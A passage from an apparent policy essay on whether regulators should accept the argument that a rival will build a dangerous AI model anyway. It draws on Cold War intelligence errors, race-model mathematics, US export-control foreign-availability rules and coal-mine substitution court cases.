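| Soviet intercontinental missiles | In February 1960, there would be 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | There were about four |

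The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had uranium, heavy water from occupied Norway and some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, and kept only a small research programme. The Allies didn't learn this until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found the physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and it carried on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned because the original reason for the project had gone, but almost nobody followed. The project also helped the Soviet Union, which the Americans hadn't been racing. Spies passed the plans to Moscow, and the first Soviet atomic bomb was close to a copy of the American one.

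That bomb came almost four years before the date the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had considered most likely, and it started an argument much like the present one. Some physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against it. Most members thought the weapon's danger to humanity far outweighed its military value, and that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to deter its use. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. President Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and in January 1950 ordered the work to continue.

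Truman was right about Soviet intentions. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb when he made his decision, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. It is less clear whether the United States needed to hurry. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still responded in time. By the end of 1953, the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons against perhaps 120 Soviet ones. If York was right, the American lead in other weapons was large enough to make a refusal in 1950 safe, even though the Soviets were building a hydrogen bomb. Parrack makes the same kind of argument about chips.

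The worst mistake was the missile gap, the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles like sausages. American analysts had few photographs to check this against, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make and tended to assume that the factories were making that many. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, usually gave the highest figures. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. New satellite photographs brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961, and the actual number was lower still. The earlier forecast had been at least 35 times too high. Although the United States was ahead, it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

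These cases don't justify discounting every warning about a rival. In 1949 the CIA made the opposite error, estimating that the Soviet Union was still four years from having a bomb. American fears were more accurate about what rivals wanted than about how much progress they had made. Germany did begin a bomb project, and the Soviet Union did want all three weapons. A claim that China wants advanced AI therefore deserves more trust than a claim that it is three months behind. Rendall and colleagues also compare technology companies, which do much of the lobbying about China, to the Air Force, because both know more than the public and gain from fear of a rival.

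Satellites could settle the argument over missiles because launch sites are large and hard to hide. Data centres are also large, and governments can roughly count the chips that go into them, so the American lead in computing power is fairly easy to check. The lead in models is much harder to check because a developer can keep its best model secret. But Amodei's limit on slowing down depends on the lead in models, and an error of a few months in estimating it could be as large as the lead itself.

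## When does approving a risky model lower the total risk?

Even an exact measurement of the American lead wouldn't settle whether reviewers should approve a particular model. Suppose a developer admits that its model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but points out that a less careful foreign rival would build one with a 6 percent chance. Approving the model because its risk is lower assumes that the world will get exactly one of the two systems and that the reviewers decide which. But the rival might finish its system, or never finish it, whatever the reviewers decide.

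### Why 2 percent can be worse than 6 percent

Reviewers need four numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the model under review causes a catastrophe, and *q* the probability that the rival's system causes one if the rival builds it. Let *s* be the chance that the rival builds its system after a refusal, and *t* the chance that it does so after an approval. Then

risk after refusal = *sq*

risk after approval = *p* + (1 − *p*)*tq*

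The term in brackets is there because the rival's system can cause the catastrophe only if the approved model hasn't already caused it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 2 percent, *q* 6 percent, *s* 50 percent and *t* 45 percent. Refusal then carries a risk of 3.0 percent and approval a risk of about 4.6 percent, although the approved model is only a third as dangerous as the rival's. Approval is riskier because it adds the whole risk of the approved model while leaving most of the risk from the rival. It would be safer only if it cut the rival's chance of building from 50 percent to below about 17 percent.

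The general condition is that approval lowers the total risk only if

*p* < *q*(*s* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *tq*)

When the risks are small, the divisor is close to 1, so approval lowers the total risk only if the approved model's risk is less than roughly the rival's risk multiplied by the drop in the rival's chance of building. In the table, *p* stays at 2 percent and *q* at 6 percent, and only the rival's behavior changes.

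| Rival builds after refusal (*s*) | Rival builds after approval (*t*) | Total risk after refusal | Total risk after approval | Highest *p* at which approval is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 17% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 45% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 90% | 85% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 0.3% |

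Comparing 2 percent with 6 percent is the right test only in the top row, where refusal makes the rival's system certain and approval prevents it. When people say that someone else will build it anyway, they usually mean something closer to the bottom row. A rival so determined that it is 90 percent likely to go ahead after a refusal will probably go ahead after an approval too. Evidence of its determination therefore raises both *s* and *t*, and only the difference between them supports approval.

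A company might drop a project once a competitor has taken the customers, but a state that fears falling behind seems less likely to stop because its rival has moved further ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, kept working on an atomic bomb after the United States built one.

Approval could also help by making the rival's system less dangerous, for instance if the approved model strengthened the defences of hospitals and power grids. If *t* stays at 45 percent, the approved model would have to cut *q* from 6 percent to about 2.3 percent. Such a cut is possible, but a developer that relies on it should show how its model would achieve it.

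The formula treats the two dangers as independent, which they may not be. If both systems could fail for the same reason, safe use of the approved model would be some evidence that the rival's is safe too. But even if the rival's system would fail in every case where the approved one fails, the risk after approval would drop only from 4.6 to 3.8 percent, which is still higher than the risk after refusal.

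### How bad would a rival's lead be?

So far the example counts only catastrophes, but many governments would fear a rival's lead even if the rival's system worked perfectly. Suppose the rival has a 50 percent chance of taking the lead after a refusal and a 10 percent chance after an approval. Reviewers then need to decide how bad that lead would be compared with a catastrophe. The table scores a catastrophe as 100 points of harm, so the earlier risks of 3.0 and 4.6 percent become 3.0 and 4.6 points. It then adds the expected harm from a rival's lead to each.

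| Harm of a rival's lead (catastrophe = 100) | Expected harm after refusal | Expected harm after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 28.0 | 9.6 |

Approval becomes the better choice once a rival's lead is more than about 4 percent as bad as a catastrophe. Two officials who agree on every probability could therefore reach opposite decisions, and no test of the model can show which of them is right. An official who expects a rival to use its lead to impose a permanent dictatorship might put the figure at 50 percent, while one who expects lost export orders and a few tense years might put it below 1 percent.

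The threshold also depends on how much approval reduces the rival's chance of leading. If approval cut that chance only from 50 to 40 percent, the rival's lead would have to be about 16 percent as bad as a catastrophe for approval to lower the total risk. An international body would also have trouble agreeing on which outcomes count as harms, since its members might include both competitors. The Chinese government would see an American lead as the harm that approval causes.

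The same value judgement affects whether rivals can agree to hold back. *Axios* called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the comparison. In its simple game, two sides either build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing happens. If one builds, it either wins or loses control of its system and dooms everyone. A side that expects the other to pause does better by pausing too whenever

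probability of doom > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* how bad doom would be. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A side that expects the other to build will still build, so both need a way to check.

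One reader of the essay replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing could value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold. A pause also has no downside in the game, but in reality people die while they wait for the benefits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether players race. In its model, everyone suffers equally from a disaster, whoever causes it, so the disaster doesn't affect a player's choice between deploying now and waiting. The remaining motive is the fear that someone else will deploy first. The two games differ mainly in whether holding back can prevent the disaster. A greater danger gives each side a stronger reason to pause when both might do so, but it deters neither when each is sure the other will go ahead, because *s* is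 then 100 percent in either player's calculation.

### Followers that copy the leader

These calculations all assume that the rival works alone and that the reviewers' decision affects its pace only by changing its motives. But a rival that learns from the leading models may progress faster after an approval because it has a better model to copy, so *t* could be higher than *s*. If approval raised the rival's chance of building its system from 50 to 60 percent in the first example, the total risk after approval would be about 5.5 percent. When *t* is higher than *s*, approving a model can't lower the total risk of catastrophe, however safe the model is, unless it also makes the rival's system less dangerous.

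The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, put the American lead at four to eight months in August 2026. It estimated that if American companies stopped altogether, Chinese developers would still need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from training on American models' answers and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

A rough calculation shows how much copying those two estimates imply. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by closing a fixed share of the gap each month. When the leader stops, copying is fast at first, then slows as there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research goes at a steady speed and it was keeping pace before the halt,

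catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lead that takes twelve months to close gives a ratio of 2, which makes *u* about 3.9. Copying then supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. With a lead of four months the share is 94 percent, and with a lead of eight months it is 58 percent. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81 percent for the six-month lead.

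These percentages depend on a guess that catching up would take a year, and nobody has measured the share directly. The essay *America First* argues that if Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, the United States could slow AI progress everywhere without a treaty. It calls its case speculative and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model depends on the public abilities of American models. It also notes that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American companies now use. They could probably do more of their own research if there were less to copy.

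Still, the possibility weakens the rival claim considerably. A developer can't say that its competitors keep up by copying its models and also that holding back its next model would have no effect on them. The size of the effect depends on the kind of access the reviewers approve. Rivals can train on a model's answers only if they can get enough of them, and a model that anyone can use gives them more answers to train on than one that only a few hospitals can use. Even keeping the model inside the company may not keep it from rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop a determined government from stealing it.

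Copying gives the leader only limited room to slow down, however. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped completely. But the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by using less than 1 percent of its computing power to improve its models, because at the same level of capability the follower's own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's at full speed. This result follows directly from the assumption that the follower relies on copying. If the follower's own research were better, the leader would have much less room to slow down.

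### What models of AI races add

Approving or refusing a model can also change how carefully other developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is one of the earliest mathematical models of this problem. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level it chose.

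A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − *e* points if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a small chance of overtaking another, but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The balance between the two gives

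safety level = *k* ÷ (*n* × *e*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *k* the range of possible skill, from 0 to *k*. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win if it stays careful, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the best team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and winning. The closer the race, the less careful the best team can be. When *k* and *e* are both 1, the average risk of disaster is as follows.

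| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Information raises the risk because teams that learn they are close to their rivals take more chances. This supports the idea that a comfortable lead can make development safer, but only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. It also gives reviewers a reason to worry about approving several rival projects at once.

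Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Once the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. That can be rational for a company that would suffer from a competitor's disaster anyway. So a developer's willingness to build an AI model is poor evidence that the model would benefit even the developer.

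*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares competing companies with companies under a common rule. The scenario begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company bears only part of the danger it adds by going faster, but gets the whole benefit of a better chance at winning the market.

| Companies in Gan's scenario | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
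|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under the best common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

Gan fitted the scenario to a 75 percent risk with three companies, so the absolute figures aren't forecasts. The differences between the rows are more informative. If one company alone slows down, the others slow down only partly, and the industry benefits much less than it would under the common rule. This is another reason for a reviewing body to hold every developer to the same standard.

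Safety requirements reduce risk less than they should when nothing limits speed. In Gan's model, requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies respond by racing harder. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so Gan's model implies that it won't slow the race.

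In all these models, competitors make a single choice and stick to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can at full speed. Whenever the best AI model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

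If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, permanent racing stops being stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. At levels of danger in between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Both would generally do better if both held back, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one numerical example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing too. The leader gains by slowing down if the rival would respond by holding back as well.

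Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, *s* depends partly on what the rival government expects. It could become less likely to build if it sees a refusal as the start of mutual restraint. If it expects the American government to change course within months, the refusal might have no effect or might encourage it to hurry.

Information has a different effect here than in the 2016 model, where teams can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to cut. Here they can use it to catch a cheat and respond. When companies keep new models secret for a while before release, a cheat can build a larger lead before the other company notices, so restraint becomes harder to sustain. Letting inspectors see unreleased models could help to stop a race, though publishing a table of who is ahead could make one worse.

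*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Their unsafe choices depended on their opponent's actions and their fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. If governments behave the same way, an approval that puts a rival further behind could make the rival's system more dangerous, which would raise *q*. The game is thin evidence about governments, but it weighs against the hope that a rival will give up once it is losing.

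The design of the review can matter too. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, compares a minimum standard with a compulsory waiting period. It considers two companies that each want to release first, so both release too early. A minimum standard fixes this, because neither can gain by submitting an unfinished model. A waiting period makes things worse if companies must stop work on a model when they submit it. They submit earlier to keep their place in the queue, and the public gets a worse model on the same date as before.

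That result depends on freezing the model during the review, so reviewers could avoid the problem by letting developers fix faults during that time. Qi also assumes that a model becomes less harmful as its quality improves. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model that becomes dangerous as it becomes more capable.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

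If nobody can estimate *s* and *t* well, a government could instead decide how much delay it can afford and make development as safe as possible within that time. The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow American companies:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (for example 70 percent) and for published safety research (25 percent)
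- a rule that companies may use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those at least nine months old
- a risk ceiling, meaning a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors making the estimates

The group prefers the ceiling, which, unlike a fixed share of computing power, would let a company move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. But the group thinks the ceiling would take the longest to prepare, because risk is harder to check than computing power and assessors would face pressure from the companies and perhaps from a hostile government.

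Under a limit of 1 percent a month, three companies that each ran the maximum risk for 18 months would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation rule of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It chose the figure as an example of what the United States might manage alone while staying ahead of China. The government could relax the limit if China sped up and tighten it if China slowed down. The limit would therefore reflect a judgement about China, even if the assessors who applied it looked only at the companies.

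The group would prefer an international agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, and a lead of a few months would not allow a delay that long.

Gan tests whether a government could promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, which is how long the AI Futures Project estimates a rival would need to catch up. Gan's starting point also comes from the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, AI progressing at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75 percent chance that humans lose control during that time.

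Gan's ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, slightly looser than the group's example. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The companies have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows, but they also have to develop the models in that time. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

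In one plan that works, the companies spend the first year entirely on safety research. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so they can then repeat their original development schedule with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent if they develop at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The plan works as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If the research is fully as productive as assumed, the risk falls to 2 percent.

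The plan would feel more severe than a 13 percent loss suggests, because customers would get no services at all for the first two and a half years. The five-year loss is small because full services then resume, and computing power grows so fast in the scenario that the later years account for most of the value. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a different plan would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent and leave an 8 percent risk.

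All the main inputs are judgements. Gan took the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and notes that surveys of AI researchers typically give 5 to 10 percent. Gan based the productivity of safety research on another of the group's judgements, that outside risk assessments and a ceiling could cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. So the risk would fall from 75 to 8 percent if the group's judgements are right, but someone who starts from a 5 percent risk should expect a much smaller absolute reduction.

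Gan's calculation also leaves out the rival. The deadline is a fixed number, and nothing the companies do before it affects whether, how soon or how safely the rival builds its system. The model therefore can't show whether approval would be safer than refusal. It shows only how much safety a government might gain from a year's delay if that year is available.

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds the rival to the same scenario. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leading country alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If the follower also pauses, it falls to 27 percent. Almost all the benefit of a one-year pause therefore comes from the leader's pause. A longer pause would have to include both countries, because the follower would overtake a leader that stopped alone for more than a year.

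Those low figures depend on the assumption that once one country finishes, the danger from the other ends too, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it also finishes, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79 percent risk instead of 7 percent. In the first example, the same assumption would mean that a safe winner makes the rival's system harmless. Although it is still only an assumption, this is by far the strongest argument for letting a careful developer finish first.

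The companion model also gives a reason to be careful about when to slow down. If a rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. The ceiling holds the leader back mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build a very capable system with fewer precautions. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. Bostrom's advice to pause just before release assumes that no rival is close behind. If one is, the last few months are when researchers can learn most from a pause, but also when a pause is most likely to let the rival catch up.

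## How have courts and licensing agencies judged the claim that others will do it anyway?

A developer who tells reviewers that a rival will build the same system anyway is making a kind of prediction that governments have heard for decades. American exporters argue that foreign firms already sell the machine they want to ship, and export officials accept that argument when the exporter proves it through a set procedure. Mining companies argue that somebody else will dig the coal if they don't, and courts in the United States and Australia have rejected that argument in cases where nobody had proved it.

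### What an exporter has to prove

The United States requires licences to export many civilian goods that have military uses, such as machines for making computer chips. Until the 1970s, officials could restrict a product even if other countries sold it freely. In 1977 Congress told the president to stop doing so unless national security required it. The resulting rules appear in *Part 768* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department branch that handles export licences. They concern foreign availability, which means that buyers can get the restricted product outside the United States.

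An exporter can ask the bureau to lift a restriction altogether or to reverse the refusal of a particular licence. Either way, the evidence has to meet four criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The destination country makes the product or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, an eyewitness who saw it in use |
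| Non-US source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | A list of components and their makers |
| Sufficient quantity | For a country such as China, enough to meet its military needs | Production rates, stocks, spare factory capacity |
| Comparable quality | The product matches the American one in function, performance, service life and similar respects | A sample, or a comparison by an independent laboratory |

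Together, the evidence must show that the restriction is ineffective. For a country such as China, this means the country could get goods that would add significantly to its military strength even if the restriction stayed in place. The question about rival AI projects is similar, since approval can help only if it changes what the rival does. But the bureau usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion, and the evidence must be about products that already exist. A forecast that a Chinese firm will have a similar machine next year doesn't show that the machine is available now.

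Some of the smaller rules would matter a great deal for AI. The bureau asks how far the foreign product depends on American technology, which would be hard to judge for a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers. When the bureau reverses a refusal, it approves only the items, countries and quantities in the application, and it can't approve a sale that would itself defeat the restriction. Without these limits, exporters could each win a small exception and together sell everything the restriction was meant to withhold.

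The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a product is available abroad, after consulting the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. If an exporter made the claim, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. Even if the Secretary finds that the product is available abroad, the president can keep the restriction on national-security grounds for six months, and can extend it by up to twelve more. Meanwhile, the government has to negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply, and the bureau has to publish the president's reasons and an estimate of the economic impact. If the talks fail, the bureau must lift the restriction.

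### How often has the argument succeeded?

In the early years the claim rarely succeeded, and officials were slow to judge it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 35 assessments begun by July 1987, of which officials had finished nine. In two, they lifted restrictions because of foreign supply, one on saws that cut silicon wafers and the other on infrared laser detectors. In three, they decided that the existing rules hadn't required a licence. In the other four, they found that the product wasn't available abroad.

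The nine finished assessments took 16 months on average, although the standard was 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. Officials had trouble getting information about foreign companies' products. The Defense Department also disputed many findings that a product was available abroad, but had never disputed a finding that one was unavailable. The Commerce Department believed it could decide without Defense's agreement. The auditors thought Commerce was reluctant to do so, which it denied. Defense asked the president for an override in four cases. He declined in three of them, which concerned precision grinders, wire-bonding machines and 16-bit microcomputers.

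A 16-month procedure would be of little use to an AI developer whose model may be out of date in 15 months. But officials worked faster in a later case. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for makers of chipmaking equipment, claimed that Chinese firms already produced a type of plasma etching machine, which uses electrically charged gas to carve circuits into silicon. American firms needed a licence to sell China any machine designed to carve features of 65 nanometres or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for model names, the makers' locations, production quantities, sales figures and test results in its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014).

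In China, they visited a manufacturer of the machines and a chip factory that used a Chinese-made machine. In February 2015, five months after they opened the assessment, they announced in the Federal Register (2015) that Chinese manufacturers could supply the country with comparable machines in sufficient quantity. The United States then prepared to ask the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to drop the machines from its list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* still refers exporters to this case.

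SEMI had a commercial interest in the answer, as AI developers would, but the officials didn't have to rely on its claims. The finding covered only one class of machine and didn't give exporters the right to sell China anything better.

### Coal from somewhere else

The American government has sometimes made the same argument. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the government's land, approved four leases for about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's supply. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 6 percent of national emissions in 2008.

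By law, the agency had to compare the environmental effects of issuing the leases with those of refusing them. It concluded that refusal would make no real difference to emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, agencies had used this "perfect substitution" theory repeatedly.

Two environmental groups sued, and in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit found that the agency had no evidence for its theory that other mines would replace the coal. The agency hadn't examined how much coal other mines could produce, how fast they could produce it or what they would charge, and it had predicted in its own documents that replacement coal would be more expensive. The judges also called the theory irrational,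 because power companies burn less coal when it costs more. A government forecast that the agency had used elsewhere in its analysis included a scenario in which coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 and Americans used 16 percent less of it.

The environmental groups had offered no figures when they first objected, but the judges still expected the agency to supply the evidence, since it was relying on the theory to justify its decision. They didn't require it to use any particular economic model. Judge Bobby Baldock agreed with the result but wrote separately that basic economics settled the case and that the court had no need to comment on climate science.

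The groups won only a limited victory. The judges ordered the agency to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining under three of them. The law also allowed the agency to choose the more harmful option if it gave rational reasons. A similar ruling on an AI model could come too late to help if the developer had already made the model available for download.

### Partial substitution

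The judges' economic point is easiest to see with a small invented example. Suppose a government refuses a mine that would have produced 100 tons of coal. The price rises because there is less coal for sale. For each dollar it rises, other mines dig 15 more tons and buyers use 5 tons less. A rise of five dollars therefore closes the gap, with other mines supplying 75 tons and buyers giving up 25. In general,

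share replaced = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the extra amount that other mines supply for each dollar and *b* the amount that buyers give up. Other mines replace all the coal only if buyers ignore the price, or if those mines can produce as much as anyone wants without charging more.

The effect on emissions also depends on what replaces the coal. The last two rows of the table assume that buyers replace the missing 25 tons with natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity.

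| What happens after refusal | Emissions avoided (refused mine's emissions = 100) |
|---|---|
| Other mines replace all 100 tons | 0 |
| Other mines replace 75 tons; buyers do without the rest | 25 |
| Other mines replace 75 tons; buyers switch to gas for the rest | 12.5 |
| The same, but the replacement coal emits 20 percent more per ton | −2.5 |

In the last row, refusal slightly increases emissions even though other mines replace only three-quarters of the coal. So a court that rejects perfect substitution hasn't shown that refusal helps. Showing that requires estimates of how much is replaced and how harmful the replacement is.

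A rough calculation for Wyoming suggests what the agency left out. The two mines produced 230 million of the roughly 1,160 million tons of coal mined nationally each year. If losing them raised the price of coal by 10 percent, and buyers reacted as strongly as in the government's forecast, Americans would use about 36 million tons less a year, and other mines would replace about 84 percent of the lost coal. Annual emissions from coal would fall by about 60 million tons, although some other fuel would add part of that back. The agency could perhaps have defended claiming that other mines would replace most of the coal.

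Substitution works somewhat differently for AI models than for coal. If a comparable model is already on sale and its maker has enough chips, that maker could serve nearly all of the refused model's customers without raising the price much, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing. But building a new frontier model is slow and expensive, and a foreign government may pay for one whatever the market price. The coal cases are therefore a better guide to what evidence reviewers should ask for than to how much substitution they should expect.

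### The Rocky Hill mine

An Australian judge considered the same argument in 2019 when deciding whether a coal mine should open. New South Wales had refused Gloucester Resources permission to mine coking coal, which is used to make steel, at Rocky Hill, and the company appealed. The judge decided the case afresh on its merits, whereas in many other leading climate cases judges only checked whether an official had acted lawfully (Walker 2019, *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*).

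Brian Preston, chief judge of the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019), refused permission too, partly because of the mine's effect on the valley and partly because of its emissions. Mining and burning the coal would have emitted about 38 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The company argued that if Australia didn't supply the coal, new mines in India or Indonesia would, and that emissions might even rise because many countries had lower environmental standards than Australia. This argument is similar to the claim that if reviewers refuse a model, a less careful foreign developer will build it.

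Preston found no proof of either claim. Experts on both sides agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, so there was little reason to expect dirtier foreign mines to supply the coal instead. Nobody had produced evidence on the prices and supplies that would determine whether a foreign mine could replace this one. It was also uncertain whether India or Indonesia would approve new mines. India already taxed coal, and developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines.

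Two of these answers are hard to reconcile. If other Australian mines would have supplied the steelmakers, much the same amount of coal might have been burned anyway. That weakens the company's claim that refusal would increase emissions, but it supports the claim that refusal would make little difference. Preston also argued on principle that an unacceptable impact "does not become acceptable" because some hypothetical and uncertain project might cause it too. That argument is persuasive when the alternative is uncertain, as Preston thought it was here, but less so when the alternative is already happening, since reviewers would then have to explain what their refusal was meant to prevent.

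The company had also suggested that cuts in emissions elsewhere could make up for the mine's emissions. Preston replied that an applicant could commit to a particular remedy, such as planting trees, but couldn't rely on unspecified action by somebody else. An AI developer might similarly argue that its model would protect people from a rival's. On Preston's reasoning, the developer should have to say which defenders would get the model and what they would do with it.

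### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

American judges now have less room to question an agency's estimates. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator's study of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* gives the two grounds: the lower court had shown the regulator too little deference, and the law didn't require the regulator to study projects separate from the railway in time or place.

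ACOEL, a college of environmental lawyers, quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh as writing that courts shouldn't "micromanage" agency choices that fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* adds that judges don't have to cancel an approval every time they find a fault in the review behind it. The Tenth Circuit had already taken that approach when it left the coal leases in force.

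The justices didn't rule on perfect substitution, and an agency that assumes it without any evidence could still lose. But an agency with some evidence that other mines would replace nearly all the coal now has a better chance of winning, even if the judges would have preferred a different estimate. It might also argue that emissions from distant power stations are too remote to need an estimate. American courts might therefore not make AI reviewers test claims about rivals properly, so the reviewers' own rules would have to require the evidence.

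### George and the weapons laboratory

The export officials and judges were mostly deciding whether the claim was true. Philosophers have asked whether the claim, even if true, would be a good excuse.
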